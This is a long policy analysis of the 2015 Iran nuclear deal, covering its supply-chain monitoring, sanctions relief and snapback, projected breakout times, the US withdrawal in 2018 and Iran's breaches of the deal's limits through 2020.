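A secret enrichment plant would need uranium and centrifuges, so the deal extended monitoring to the places where Iran produced them. For 25 years, the IAEA would track all of Iran's uranium ore concentrate, the powder that mills make from mined ore, and check that it all went to the declared conversion plant at Isfahan. To supply a hidden plant, Iran would have had to produce or import concentrate without the agency noticing.

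For 20 years inspectors would also count and number every rotor tube and bellows, the flexible joint between sections of a rotor. Iran had to declare the machines that made these parts, and the IAEA could monitor them continuously. A rotor missing from the count could expose a secret programme before its centrifuges had enriched anything, which cameras and seals at known enrichment plants could not do.

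Iran also had to buy sensitive nuclear equipment through an approved channel. The Joint Commission, made up of Iran and the other parties, oversaw the deal. One of its working groups reviewed each proposed sale and normally had 30 working days to decide. Any purchase outside the channel would break the rules, even if the buyer claimed a civilian purpose.

If the IAEA suspected secret work at an undeclared site, it would explain its concerns and ask Iran for clarification. If Iran's answer did not satisfy it, the agency could request access, and the two sides then had 14 days to agree. If they failed, the Joint Commission had seven days to advise on a solution, and Iran had three more days to carry it out, for a total of 24 days. Five votes from the commission's eight members were enough for a decision, so the United States, the three European states and the EU could outvote Iran, Russia and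 China. The deal set no deadline for the initial questions and answers, so the whole process could take longer than 24 days.

These measures did more than the rest of the deal to reduce the danger that breakout estimates leave out. They made it harder to divert material or parts from the known supply chain, but offered less protection if Iran already had an unknown stock of rotors or a secret source of uranium.

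### Sanctions relief and snapback

Iran got most of its sanctions relief only after it made the main physical changes to its nuclear programme. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the IAEA certified that Iran had eliminated 98 percent of its uranium stock, removed more than 13,000 centrifuges and taken out the core of the Arak reactor. Implementation Day followed on 16 January 2016, when the UN ended seven earlier resolutions on the programme, though they could be reinstated, and the EU lifted sanctions on banking, insurance, oil, shipping and much else.

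The United States stopped applying nuclear-related sanctions to foreign companies that did business with Iran. It still barred American companies from most trade with the country, although it agreed to license sales of passenger aircraft and imports of Iranian carpets and food. The president suspended the sanctions laws by waiver, which made the American concessions easier to reverse than Iran's removal of thousands of centrifuges. He promised to ask Congress to end the laws after eight years, or sooner if the IAEA concluded that all of Iran's nuclear material was in peaceful use.

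The other parties also wanted a way to restore UN sanctions if Iran cheated. Ordinarily the Security Council can impose sanctions only if nine of its fifteen members vote for them and no permanent member uses its veto, so Russia or China could have protected Iran. Snapback removed that obstacle by changing the question put to the vote. A party that believed Iran was violating the deal could take the complaint through these steps:

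| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| The Joint Commission tries to resolve the complaint | 15 days |
| Foreign ministers, a three-member advisory board, or both at once consider it | 15 days |
| The Joint Commission considers the board's opinion | Up to 5 days |
| The complaining party notifies the Security Council, which votes on continuing the sanctions relief | 30 days |

If the Council did not adopt a resolution within 30 days to continue the relief, the old sanctions would return unless the Council decided otherwise. A permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto that resolution. Russia and China could not prevent their return, because a veto can only block a resolution. Germany could also start the process, but it has no permanent seat, so it would have to rely on an ally's veto or on the resolution falling short of nine votes.

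The whole sequence takes 65 days if nobody extends it, slightly longer than the two-month breakout time that Kerry gave for Iran in 2014. With a one-year breakout time, about ten months would remain after the sequence ended, provided that the complaint came as soon as Iran began its dash. The parties could reimpose UN sanctions before Iran had enough material for a bomb, though the sanctions might not change its behaviour in time.

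Snapback restored the old UN resolutions together, so it could not match the penalty to a small violation. The sanctions would not apply retroactively to contracts that companies had signed under the deal. Iran stated in the text that it would treat their return as grounds to stop performing its own commitments, in whole or in part. A government that used snapback therefore risked losing the limits and inspections it wanted to enforce. The option would lapse in October 2025, ten years after the deal came into effect. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015), which endorsed the deal and carried its text as an annex, was due to expire on the same day.

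### The figure missing from the text

Iran accepted limits on centrifuges, uranium and research, and American officials calculated that together these would produce a one-year breakout time. The deal's main text and nuclear annex don't mention breakout or require Iran to stay a year away from a bomb's worth of material. They use "one year" only for other deadlines, such as the time allowed for shipping out Arak's spent fuel.

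According to Crisis Group, leaving the one-year figure out made the deal easier to verify, because even the negotiating governments made different assumptions about breakout time. To include it, the parties would have had to agree on the size of a bomb, the output of an IR-1 and how fast Iran could reinstall stored machines. The United States would also have had to explain a method it kept classified. Leaving the figure out probably also made the limits easier for Iran to accept. The text describes them as "voluntary measures" and part of Iran's own long-term plan, whereas a promise about breakout time would have implied that Iran might want a bomb.

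The parties could not enforce the one-year breakout time directly, because a complaint had to concern something that Iran had promised, and Iran had not promised a breakout time. If new evidence showed that IR-1s worked better than the Americans had assumed, the estimate might fall to nine months without Iran violating the deal. One kilogram of enriched uranium gas over the 300-kilogram limit would violate the deal but shorten the estimated breakout time by only about six hours. The complaining party would decide whether a violation was "significant" enough to take to the Security Council.

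Iran had never promised a one-year breakout time, so it could last only as long as the limits that produced it. The cap of 5,060 centrifuges would end after ten years, five years before the limits on the enriched uranium stockpile and the enrichment level.

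## How long would the deal have kept Iran a year away?

Iran kept to the deal's main limits from 16 January 2016 until May 2019, a year after the United States left and long before any of those limits was due to expire. What would have happened later can only be projected, and the best projections rely on an enrichment plan that Iran and the other parties kept confidential.

### The record from 2016 to 2019

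In July 2016, the deal's first anniversary, the US government cited IAEA reports confirming Iran's compliance and estimated breakout time at about a year, up from two to three months. The United States Institute of Peace (USIP) reprints the statement. Complaints about Iran's conduct in this period concerned small quantities or side issues.

One was heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen and lets a reactor run on natural uranium. The deal's nuclear annex, published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) as *Annex I*, required Iran to offer for export any heavy water beyond its needs, estimated at 130 tonnes until the rebuilt Arak reactor started up. Iran exceeded that figure, and the United States then bought some of the surplus. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *Iran deal add-on will relax nuclear restrictions after Year 10, report says*, critics said Washington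 had rewarded a violation, while the White House said it had removed material that Iran might have stored for a weapons programme. Centrifuge plants don't use heavy water, so the overrun did not affect the one-year estimate.

In 2016 the Institute for Science and International Security reported that the Joint Commission had granted Iran exemptions from some limits, including exemptions for enriched uranium in nuclear waste and laboratory contamination (Iran Watch, *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline*). The State Department's spokesman replied that breakout time was still "about a year long" (Iran Watch, *State Department Spokesperson John Kirby Addresses ISIS Report on JCPOA Exemptions*). The reply is plausible because Iran would have had to recover such uranium before it could enrich it further.

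A third dispute, over centrifuge parts, mattered more for breakout. The deal let Iran make only the parts it needed for permitted work, and the Institute thought Iran was making, or trying to make, more than it needed to replace broken machines. A stockpile of spare parts would help Iran add centrifuges quickly once it decided to.

None of this changed the official American estimate. The Washington Times (2018) reported that in February 2018, while President Trump was attacking the deal, the annual US intelligence assessment still put breakout time at about a year, "provided Iran continues to adhere to the deal's major provisions". Coats (2019), in *Worldwide Threat Assessment of the US Intelligence Community*, gave the same figure in January 2019, eight months after the American withdrawal. He added that Iran had announced preparations to expand its enrichment capacity within the deal's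 limits.

These assessments are good evidence that Iran was observing the limits. They do not settle the older argument about whether the limits kept breakout time at a year, or at only seven months if Iran reinstalled its stored IR-2m centrifuges.

### The confidential plan

The deal's published text included little about what Iran could do with its centrifuges after the tenth year. It referred instead to Iran's long-term enrichment plan, which the Associated Press obtained in July 2016. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran's Long-Term Centrifuge Enrichment Plan* (2016) then reproduced the plan's sections.

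From the start of year 11, Iran would take IR-2m centrifuges and IR-4s, which have similar output, out of storage, begin enriching with them and phase out its IR-1s. By the end of year 13 it could have between 2,500 and 3,500 of the two types combined, with the lower limit applying if each machine produced 5 SWU a year or more and the higher if each produced 3.6 or less. Either way, capacity would rise at a steady rate over the three years to about 12,500 SWU a year, two and a half times the starting capacity of roughly 5,060.

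The formula did not count output above 5 SWU per machine, so Iran could run 2,500 machines producing 6 SWU each and reach 15,000 SWU. This gave Iran an incentive to make its centrifuges spin faster, which the Institute thought difficult but achievable.

The next table combines the plan with the limits in the annex. It counts years from 16 January 2016, so year 10 ends in January 2026. The Associated Press and the Institute both put the start of year 11 in 2027, apparently a year too late. Like the Institute's estimates, those in the table scale the official twelve months down as capacity rises.

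| Point in the schedule | What Iran could newly do | Estimated breakout time |
|---|---|---|
| End of year 8, January 2024 | Make up to 200 IR-6s and 200 IR-8s a year, without rotors | 12 months |
| Middle of year 9, July 2024 | Test up to 30 IR-6s and 30 IR-8s with uranium | 12 months |
| End of year 10, January 2026 | Exceed 5,060 IR-1s; start enriching with IR-2ms and IR-4s; make complete IR-6s and IR-8s | 12 months, starting to fall |
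| End of year 11, January 2027 | Run about 7,500 SWU of capacity | 8 months |
| End of year 12, January 2028 | Run about 10,000 SWU, plus test cascades of up to 150 IR-6s and 84 IR-8s | 5 to 6 months |
| End of year 13, January 2029 | Install any number of IR-2ms and IR-4s | 4 months |
| End of year 14, January 2030 | Continue expanding | 2 to 3.5 months |
| End of year 15, January 2031 | Exceed 300 kg of gas and 3.67 percent; enrich at Fordow | 1 to 3 months |
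| During year 16 | Hold enough 3.67 percent gas for a bomb | 2 to 6 weeks |

The figures after year 13 are the least certain because the plan stops there. The longer time in each range assumes that Iran kept adding capacity at the pace of years 11 to 13. The shorter time assumes 5,000 new machines a year at 3.7 SWU each, the output the Institute reports for IR-2ms in full-size cascades. Iran had once installed IR-1s at about that rate, but the newer machines are harder to make. Iran had said it wanted 100,000 SWU a year after year 13, which would take about 27,000 IR-2ms.

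In its report on the leak, the Associated Press said that breakout time would fall to six months or less once the new machines were in place. Mark Toner, a State Department spokesman, answered that it would not "go off a cliff" or halve by year 11. Both statements fit the plan, since the estimate in the table halves during year 12. The plan does contradict *Appendix D*, a guide to breakout calculations in which the Arms Control Association reassured readers that Iran's overall enrichment capacity would stay the same in years 11 to 13.

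American officials said breakout time would decline gradually because the 300-kilogram limit on the stock would last until year 15. The limit did help, but less so as enrichment capacity grew. At the capacity allowed in the first ten years, the separative-work formula gives a breakout time of 11.6 months with the limit and about five months if Iran had all the 3.67 percent gas it needed, so the limit added more than six months. At the capacity planned for the end of year 13, the figures are 3.6 and 1.6 months, so the limit would have added two.

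### Four months or ten weeks

In August 2015, after talking to American and European officials, the Institute estimated that breakout in year 13 would take six months. When it saw the plan a year later, it cut the estimate to four. It added about 975 SWU for the IR-6 cascade and 1,092 for the IR-8 cascade to the 12,500 from the main machines, for a total of 14,567. That is roughly three times the original capacity, so the Institute divided twelve months by three. Under the plan's wording, the main total may already include the test cascades, in which case the estimate would be nearer five months. The Institute acknowledged that simple scaling can underestimate breakout time.

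The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, estimated a breakout time of about ten weeks without having seen the plan. It worked from the annex, which let Iran make 200 IR-6s and 200 IR-8s a year from the end of year 8. It counted an IR-6 as five IR-1s and an IR-8 as seventeen, so each year's production was worth 4,400 IR-1s. Five years of production plus the original 5,060 machines is equivalent to about 27,000 IR-1s. If 5,060 IR-1s would take fifty-two weeks, 27,000 would take just under ten.

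The Center counted the machines Iran could make, while the Institute counted those Iran planned to run. Under the annex, new IR-6s and IR-8s would be stored under IAEA seal or camera until the plan called for them, and by the end of year 13 it called for only 234. The Center also credited the IR-8 with the seventeenfold output that Iranian officials claimed. The Institute used 13 SWU, or 80 percent of the theoretical figure, for the IR-8, which in 2016 had not yet enriched any uranium. But the Center missed the IR-2ms and IR-4s, which made up most of the planned capacity.

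For the machines Iran would have had running, four months is the better estimate. The Center's figure is still useful as a warning about stored centrifuges. Iran could have built as many as 1,000 IR-6s and 1,000 IR-8s by then, and at the Institute's output figures they would produce 19,500 SWU a year, more than all the installed machines combined. How much this would shorten breakout depends on how fast Iran could connect them, which experts also disagreed about for the IR-2ms in 2015.

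### "Almost down to zero"

President Obama had raised the problem himself before the deal was complete. In April 2015 he told NPR, the American public radio network, that a "more relevant fear" than hoarded uranium was that in "year 13, 14, 15" Iran would have advanced centrifuges, and breakout time would have shrunk "almost down to zero." A moment later he contradicted this for year 13 by saying that the deal purchased "for 13, 14, 15 years assurances that the breakout is at least a year."

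Republicans, including House Speaker John Boehner, cited Obama's first remark as a sign of weakness (KCUR, 2015). The State Department said the president had misspoken, but Benjamin Netanyahu was still quoting him in July. When NPR asked Obama again in August, he said that after fifteen years breakout time "shrinks back down to roughly where it is now", which was "a matter of months" (GBH, 2015).

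Judged against the plan, the April fear was premature. At the end of year 13, Iran would still have been about four months from having enough material for a bomb, and the cap on its stock would have lasted two more years. But the August correction was too optimistic about the years after that. In year 16, Iran could lawfully have enriched above 3.67 percent. At the slower pace in the table, it could have made enough 20 percent uranium for a bomb in about three months, and could then have enriched it to weapons grade in about eleven days. Such a stock would alarm other governments, but the deal would have allowed it by then.

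The promise of a year for thirteen to fifteen years also went further than American policy. At a White House briefing in July 2015, reprinted in USIP's *The Final Deal*, an official said the president's minimum requirement was one year of breakout time for ten years. Energy Secretary Ernest Moniz repeated this after the leak, saying the administration had been "focused on 10 years". The deal as written could be expected to meet that target, if one accepts the official starting estimate of twelve months. For those who thought breakout time was already seven months, the later decline was less steep, because the change would only give Iran permission to take its IR-2ms out of storage.

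### A timetable or a breathing space

Critics called the expiry dates "sunsets" and saw them as a timetable for Iran to reach the nuclear threshold. Iran Watch's *The Iran Deal*, an account of a panel discussion, reports that the panelists agreed the accord was Iran's "surest pathway" to threshold status. They expected that within eight to ten years Iran would be able to fuel a small arsenal quickly, with the consent of the IAEA and the United Nations, so they thought it would lose a great deal by leaving. On this reading, Iran's compliance from 2016 to 2019 was not reassuring, since a patient government that wanted the option of a bomb would also have complied.

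According to Iran Watch's timeline, the enrichment capacity Iran planned could fuel almost 50 weapons a year. The separative-work formula gives about 19 a year for the Institute's figure of 100,000 SWU, so the higher estimate must be based on a bigger plant, less work per bomb, or both.

The Bipartisan Policy Center expected Iran to have nuclear weapons capability in effect by year 16, when it would need less than about four weeks to break out. The center reasoned that other governments could not respond to a breakout faster than the deal's 30-day dispute process. Comparing breakout time with that process understates the problem, because by then snapback would have lapsed, three months before the cap on centrifuges.

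Defenders compared the deal with what Iran could do without one. Obama argued in August 2015 that if breakout time rose from a few months to a year, stayed there and then fell back, nobody would be worse off at the end. In April he had said the deal made sense even if Iran's government never changed. He also argued that a later president would have the same military options and would know far more about the programme. But Iran would not have returned to the position it was in before the deal. In 2015 it had two or three months of breakout time, first-generation centrifuges and an economy under heavy sanctions. In 2031 it could have had a few weeks of breakout time, a large plant of better centrifuges and normal trade. In exchange, the United States would have gained fifteen years and a detailed record of Iran's uranium and centrifuges.

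Some obligations outlasted the caps, including the monitoring of centrifuge parts until 2036 and of uranium ore concentrate until 2041, and the open-ended ban on weapons work. Iran also agreed to tell the IAEA about any new nuclear plant as soon as it decided to build one, for as long as its safeguards agreement lasted. The Additional Protocol gives inspectors wider access to information and undeclared places. Iran promised only to apply it provisionally and to "seek" ratification, which was up to its parliament, though defenders of the deal often described the Protocol as permanent. These measures would have made a secret plant harder to build and a dash for bomb material easier to notice, but they would not have lengthened breakout time, so there would have been only weeks to react.

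Einhorn and Nephew, two former American officials who regarded the deal as a solid foundation, wrote in *Constraining Iran’s Future Nuclear Capabilities* (2019) that its supporters, too, had always seen a need for further talks before the limits ran out. They thought a breakout time of six months could be adequate if inspectors and governments moved faster, and that negotiators had perhaps given the one-year goal too much weight compared with finding secret sites. Under the plan, Iran's breakout time would still have fallen below six months around the end of year 12.

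The defenders' case therefore depended on a second agreement, which Iran had little reason to negotiate quickly. Einhorn and Nephew judged that its leaders wanted to keep the deal they had and rebuild once the restrictions expired, so the United States would have to offer more sanctions relief to get longer limits. The 2015 timetable made such a trade harder, because the president had promised to ask Congress to end the sanctions laws, and that request was due two years before Iran could install its first additional centrifuge.

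## Why did the United States leave the deal, and could a different design have prevented it?

President Trump took the United States out of the deal on 8 May 2018, when the cap on Iran's centrifuges had nearly eight years to run and the caps on its uranium nearly thirteen. He had attacked the deal throughout his 2016 campaign, and he objected mainly to its terms. Iran was keeping to the limits, and his own administration had certified this in April and July 2017. The Congressional Research Service (2018) noted that inspectors and senior American officials had consistently reported Iranian compliance.

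### The case for leaving

A 2015 law required the president to tell Congress every 90 days whether Iran's conduct justified the sanctions relief. In October 2017, Trump refused to certify that it did. In January 2018 he said he would leave the deal unless other governments agreed by 12 May to fix its "disastrous flaws". Finnegan (2018) reported in *Trump announces US withdrawing from Iran nuclear deal* that European allies made a last effort to persuade him to stay and build on the agreement. He withdrew anyway, four days before his deadline.

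In *Remarks on the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, Trump (2018) called the expiry dates "totally unacceptable". Even if Iran fully complied, he said, it could be on the verge of breakout "in just a short period of time." That fits the projections for the early 2030s, but in 2018 the official estimate of breakout time was still about a year. He also objected that inspectors had no "unqualified right" to visit military sites, that the deal ignored ballistic missiles, and that Iran had spent its sanctions relief on missiles and armed groups across the Middle East.

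A week earlier, Benjamin Netanyahu had presented documents on Iran's past weapons research, which Israeli agents had taken from an archive in Iran. Trump called them "definitive proof" that Iran had lied about wanting only peaceful nuclear energy. The documents strengthened the case that Iran had hidden this research, but they did not show that it had exceeded any limit in the deal. The only breach of a limit that Trump cited in his *National Security Presidential Memorandum on Ceasing United States Participation* (2018) was Iran's surplus of heavy water in 2016, which had no effect on breakout time.

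The memorandum gave officials 180 days, until 4 November 2018, to restore every American sanction that the deal had lifted. In a fact sheet, the White House named Iran's energy, petrochemical and financial sectors as targets and promised companies time to wind down their business in Iran.

On 21 May Secretary of State Mike Pompeo set out twelve demands for a new agreement, in a speech reprinted in USIP's *Pompeo Issues Demands for New Iran Deal*. One was that Iran release detained citizens of the United States and its partners. The other eleven went well beyond the 2015 terms:

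| Subject | The 2015 deal | Pompeo's demands |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment and plutonium | Caps that end after 10 to 15 years | No enrichment, no reprocessing ever, and closure of the heavy-water reactor |
| Inspections | Up to 24 days to settle a disputed request for access | "Unqualified access" to every site in the country |
| Weapons research | An open-ended ban on listed activities | A full account of past work as well |
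| Missiles | No limits | No transfers to others, and no more work on nuclear-capable missiles |
| Regional conduct | No limits | Seven demands, including withdrawal from Syria and an end to support for Hezbollah, Hamas, the Houthis and the Taliban |

In return, Pompeo offered more than Iran had received in 2015. The United States would end the main parts of all its sanctions, restore full diplomatic and commercial relations and let Iran have advanced technology, but only after "tangible, demonstrated, and sustained shifts" in Iranian policy. The Los Angeles Times (2018) reported that Iran called the speech a demand for regime change. *Pompeo's Iran Plan Is a Pipe Dream* (Wolfsthal and Smith, 2018) called it a wish list without a plan for achieving any of it.

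Pompeo answered that he was only restoring an earlier consensus, since the Security Council had told Iran in 2006 to suspend enrichment. He was right about that, but Iran went on to install thousands of centrifuges anyway, which is why the powers stopped insisting on zero enrichment.

### Why Europe could not replace the lost trade

Illinois Public Media (2018) reported that France, Germany and the United Kingdom regretted the decision and urged everyone else to stay committed to the deal. They argued that the Security Council resolution endorsing the deal was still the binding legal framework. China also said it would keep implementing the deal, while Israel and Saudi Arabia welcomed the American exit.

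The remaining parties could keep their own sanctions lifted, but Iran's gains depended on whether private companies would trade with it, and the United States could punish those that did. Washington barred Americans from dealing with Iran and also threatened foreign firms that did so. In his May speech Pompeo promised to "hold those doing prohibited business in Iran to account" and acknowledged that the sanctions would cause economic difficulties for friendly countries. A European bank or manufacturer with American customers had to choose between the two markets, and for most large firms the American one was worth far more.

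On 17 May the European Commission moved to apply the blocking statute, a 1996 law that forbids European companies to comply with certain American sanctions. It also asked the European Investment Bank to help companies invest in Iran. But the statute could not force anyone to trade. A company could stop buying Iranian oil and say the business had become unprofitable, and that would have been hard to disprove in court.

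Pompeo later claimed that Iran's oil exports had fallen from nearly 2.5 million barrels a day to less than a quarter of that, according to USIP's *Mike Pompeo on Iran*. He had an interest in showing that the sanctions worked, but Europe could not have made up for a fall of anything near that size. The United States alone could therefore take away most of the benefits that it and six other parties had promised Iran.

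### A promise that an election could change

Political scientists would call this a commitment problem. Two governments could both gain from a bargain, but one cannot convince the other that it will keep its side later, when breaking the bargain may look attractive. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, only somewhat more than the number of wars between states.

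Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain the scarcity with a model of two states. One could secretly arm. The other watches it and can respond with sanctions, strikes or weapons of its own. In each round the watching state offers a reward for restraint, which it withdraws if it catches the other cheating. The arming state keeps the deal if

δ × [λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ δ × λ × G − k

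Here λ is the chance that a round of secret arming succeeds, and τ is the chance that the watching state detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is what the two sides together save by avoiding a conflict, G is what the arming state gains if it succeeds instead of being punished, k is the cost of trying, and δ discounts future payoffs. The left side is the reward the arming state risks losing, and the right side is its expected profit from cheating.

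As an invented example, suppose δ is 0.95, which makes the whole stake worth 20 over time. A conflict would leave the watching state with 13 and the arming state with 5, and destroy the other 2. Successful arming would raise the arming state's share to 12, so S is 2 and G is 7. If λ and k are both 0.1, the deal holds as long as τ is at least 0.22, meaning inspectors would need to catch only about a fifth of unfinished attempts in each round.

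Inspections can also help an attacker, because inspectors may learn where the other state's defences and leaders are. If that knowledge raised the watching state's expected result from a conflict above about 14.4, that state would do better to attack than to keep the deal, so the arming state would refuse to admit inspectors. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. They use it to explain why the 2015 deal provided for close monitoring of Iran's civilian plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives.

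Coe and Vaynman's historical cases make their argument plausible. The CIA penetrated inspection teams in Iraq in the 1990s, and Saddam Hussein obstructed visits to his palaces and security offices partly to protect himself. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections of Soviet missile plants, then decided it could not accept them at its own plants. The two sides later agreed to narrower inspections, including a sensor that could identify a banned missile leaving a factory without revealing the design of permitted ones. Coe and Vaynman apply the argument to Iran only briefly, in their conclusion, and do not test it on that case. Still, the argument suggests that the "unqualified access" Trump wanted would have been hard to get from a government that feared an American attack.

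The American exit was a different kind of failure because it was public and could be detected without inspectors. In the model, the watching state must also prefer the deal to its alternative, which in the example is a conflict worth 13. Suppose a new government believes that heavy sanctions would get it 16. Iran will not accept less than 5, so the two minimums add up to 21. Only 20 is available, so no division satisfies both, however good the monitoring. Coe and Vaynman assume that these values stay fixed and that both sides know them, but in the United States an election changed the government's estimate of its alternative.

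Vaynman argues in her book that political upheaval inside a rival state can help an agreement by making other states less sure that it will cheat, provided that they get close monitoring in return. Rouhani's election in 2013 fits this account fairly well. But close monitoring of Iran did not protect Iran from upheaval in Washington.

### What negotiators could have done differently

Critics often say that President Obama should have submitted the deal to the Senate as a treaty. In a November 2015 letter quoted by Lawfare, the State Department told Pompeo, then a congressman, that the deal "is not a treaty or an executive agreement, and is not a signed document". The department also said that the deal's success would depend on verification, not legal force, according to a passage quoted by Legal Insurrection, a conservative blog. That was a reasonable answer to the danger that Iran would cheat,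 but it did not address the danger that the United States would leave.

The deal could not have been ratified as a treaty, because that takes two-thirds of the Senate and the Republican majority was overwhelmingly opposed. If 67 senators had supported it, it would probably have been safer, mainly because so many politicians had endorsed it and less because of its legal form. The Congressional Research Service's *Withdrawal from International Agreements* (2017) describes a long and largely unresolved dispute over Congress's role in ending treaties. The United States also had a treaty with Iran, the 1955 Treaty of Amity, reproduced in the International Court of Justice's *Annexes to the Application Instituting Proceedings* (2018). Iran used it to sue over the renewed sanctions in July 2018. Ballotpedia's *Federal policy on Iran, 2017-2018* (2018) records that in October, after the court ruled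 against the United States, the United States announced that it was ending the treaty and would not comply with the ruling.

A treaty can still delay a country's withdrawal. Trump announced in 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement, but no party could give notice of withdrawal before November 2019, so the country remained a party until November 2020. A similar rule in the Iran deal could have kept the United States in it past the next presidential election. But the rule would have helped Iran only if sanctions relief had continued, and Trump could end the relief by declining to renew the waivers.

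Longer limits would have met the objection that critics pressed hardest, but the Americans would have had to offer more sanctions relief in return, much of which only Congress could grant. Longer limits might have won over some doubtful senators, but they would not have satisfied Pompeo, who wanted no enrichment at all, or resolved the complaints about missiles and militias.

Negotiators could also have tried to make Iran's benefits harder to withdraw. Repealing the sanctions laws instead of suspending them would have protected those benefits best, but Congress would not have agreed in 2015. Trump could not take back the money Iran had already received, and he complained that it amounted to "many billions of dollars, some of it in actual cash". Even with a friendlier Congress, repeal could have weakened the deterrent against cheating, because in Coe and Vaynman's model the reward deters cheating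 only if the other side can take it back. The United States would have needed relief that it could withdraw only after an Iranian breach, and so an arbiter that both sides trusted to decide whether a breach had occurred.

Giving American companies a larger share of trade with Iran would have created defenders of the deal in Washington. Pompeo himself said that Iran had "markets our businesses would love to sell into". But the main embargo still kept most American firms out, and the licensed sales of passenger aircraft were not enough to save the deal.

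Snapback penalised Iran for a breach, but the deal had no equivalent way to compensate Iran if the United States left. The Security Council could hardly have imposed a penalty, since the United States has a veto. Without a Security Council vote, other countries could have held Iran's surplus uranium in trust and returned it if sanctions came back without an Iranian breach. Returning it would have cut breakout time by more than half. It is hard to imagine Obama defending such a clause in Congress, and it would have given Trump another flaw to point to.

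Iran could penalize an American exit by no longer meeting its commitments if sanctions returned, so leaving risked a shorter breakout time. This did not deter Trump, who warned that Iran would have "bigger problems than it has ever had before" if it continued its nuclear ambitions. Iran also waited a year before acting, hoping Europe could preserve some of the trade.

A wider deal covering missiles and regional conduct would have answered more of Trump's objections than any other change, but it was also the least achievable in 2015. Iran regarded missiles as essential to its defence, and Russia began fighting on Iran's side in Syria that autumn. Inspecting missile bases would also have made the transparency–security trade-off much worse. A binding delay on leaving might have done the most to prolong the deal, but it would have needed the same Senate votes as ratification.

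### Whether the deal deserved to last

People who wanted the deal to end saw its fragility as an advantage. In their view, if the limits were going to expire and leave Iran with a large enrichment plant, a deal that was harder to leave would have tied the United States to a bad outcome. Trump argued that Obama had given up American leverage when it was at its greatest. Supporters of withdrawal saw leaving in 2018, before foreign companies had invested heavily in Iran, as a chance to recover some of it. White House press material quotes the Republican leaders of both houses of Congress, Paul Ryan and Mitch McConnell, calling the deal "deeply flawed".

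National Review's *A Trip Down Memory Lane* also made a constitutional argument, using the 2015 State Department letter to argue that the United States had never made a binding commitment. A president who avoids the Senate because he would lose there has a weak case for expecting his successor to keep the agreement. Iran knew the next president could revoke the deal, because American senators had warned its leaders of this in an open letter in March 2015. The argument shows that Trump was entitled to leave, but not that leaving was wise.

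Whether leaving the deal was wise depended on whether pressure would produce a stricter agreement. In *Top 3 Takeaways from Pompeo's New Deal for Iran*, written for the Heritage Foundation, Carafano (2018) thought the prospect of serious diplomacy would strain Iran's already divided leadership. Gary Samore, a former Obama official, thought Trump was mistaken if he believed sanctions could force Iran into a better deal. The deal's critics were right that its limits would expire, but leaving meant giving up the years when those limits would have been strongest, in the hope of an agreement that nobody had yet negotiated.

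Trump presented the withdrawal as proof that the United States "no longer makes empty threats", and he hoped it would impress North Korea, whose leader he was about to meet. But a government that is offered sanctions relief for giving up nuclear material also has to believe American promises, and the withdrawal made those harder to believe. In May 2019 Pompeo said in *Pompeo on Year After Nuclear Deal Withdrawal* that the president had kept his promise, and cited the toughest sanctions ever imposed on Iran. That month Iran began to abandon the deal's limits, and Trump's first term ended in January 2021 without a new agreement.

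## How did Iran's breakout time fall from a year to about a week?

On 8 May 2019, a year after Trump withdrew from the deal, President Rouhani announced that Iran would stop observing some of its limits. He cited the paragraphs under which Iran could cut back its commitments if sanctions returned, and gave the remaining parties 60 days to restore Iran's oil sales and banking links. Iran's breakout time was still about twelve months. In March 2022 a State Department official said it was as little as one week.

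### More uranium, then Fordow

Iran broke the limit on its stock first. On 1 July 2019 inspectors verified 205.0 kilograms of enriched uranium, above the cap of 202.8 kilograms, which is the amount of uranium in 300 kilograms of gas. Iran exceeded the 3.67 percent enrichment limit a week later. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2019), the agency's monitors at Natanz confirmed this on 8 July, the same day Iran told the agency that it was enriching to about 4.5 percent.

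Neither breach changed breakout time much. Metzler (2019) reported in *UN Atomic Watchdog* that Iran's enriched uranium stock was 241.6 kilograms on 19 August, and all but 25 kilograms of it was within the old enrichment limit. Albright and Stricker (2019) estimated in *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report Analysis* that Iran had shortened its breakout time by half a month.

*IAEA Iran Safeguards Report Analysis* (Stricker, 2019) reports that by November Iran had reinstalled two cascades of more advanced centrifuges at the Natanz pilot plant, one of 164 IR-2ms and one of 164 IR-4s. On 9 November it resumed enrichment at Fordow, where the deal had banned nuclear material for 15 years. Iran called this its fourth step, Al-Monitor (2019) reported, and said it would continue until the other parties compensated it for the American sanctions.

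Iran's stock that month was 372.3 kilograms. The Arms Control Association's *New IAEA Report Details Iran’s Retaliatory Moves* compares this with the 1,050 kilograms that Iran would need for one bomb. However, the 1,050 kilograms appears to be a weight of gas, while the IAEA's figure counts only the uranium. Iran's stock weighed about 550 kilograms as gas, about half of what it needed.

On 5 January 2020, two days after an American strike killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani, Iran announced that it would no longer observe any operational limits on its nuclear programme, though it promised to keep cooperating with inspectors. By 19 February it had 1,020.9 kilograms of enriched uranium, of which about 750 kilograms was in batches that could usefully speed a breakout. Albright and Burkhard estimated a breakout time of 3.8 months, with a range of 3.1 to 4.6 months.

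Iran's route to weapons-grade uranium has four steps, from natural uranium to 3.5 percent enrichment, then to 20, 60 and 90 percent. With enough low-enriched gas, Iran could skip the first step, which takes most of the enrichment work. Enriching to 4.5 percent instead of 3.5 also shortened the time, because Iran would need only about 900 kilograms of gas for a bomb instead of 1,250 and could finish up to 15 or 20 percent sooner.

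Once Iran had enough enriched uranium for one bomb, adding more at the same enrichment level did little to shorten its breakout time. The stock more than doubled to 2,442.9 kilograms by 2 November 2020, according to an Associated Press report carried by Israel National News, but Iran was still enriching to no more than 4.5 percent. That August, the Arms Control Association still quoted breakout estimates of three to six months.

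### Sabotage, a killing and a new law

In July 2020 an explosion wrecked a building at Natanz where Iran assembled centrifuges. On 27 November attackers on a road near Tehran killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the physicist who had led the Amad Plan, Iran's past weapons programme. Iran blamed Israel. Within a week parliament passed a law that ordered enrichment to 20 percent and an end to the wider inspections unless the United States lifted its sanctions. Rouhani's government objected that the law would harm diplomacy, but carried it out.

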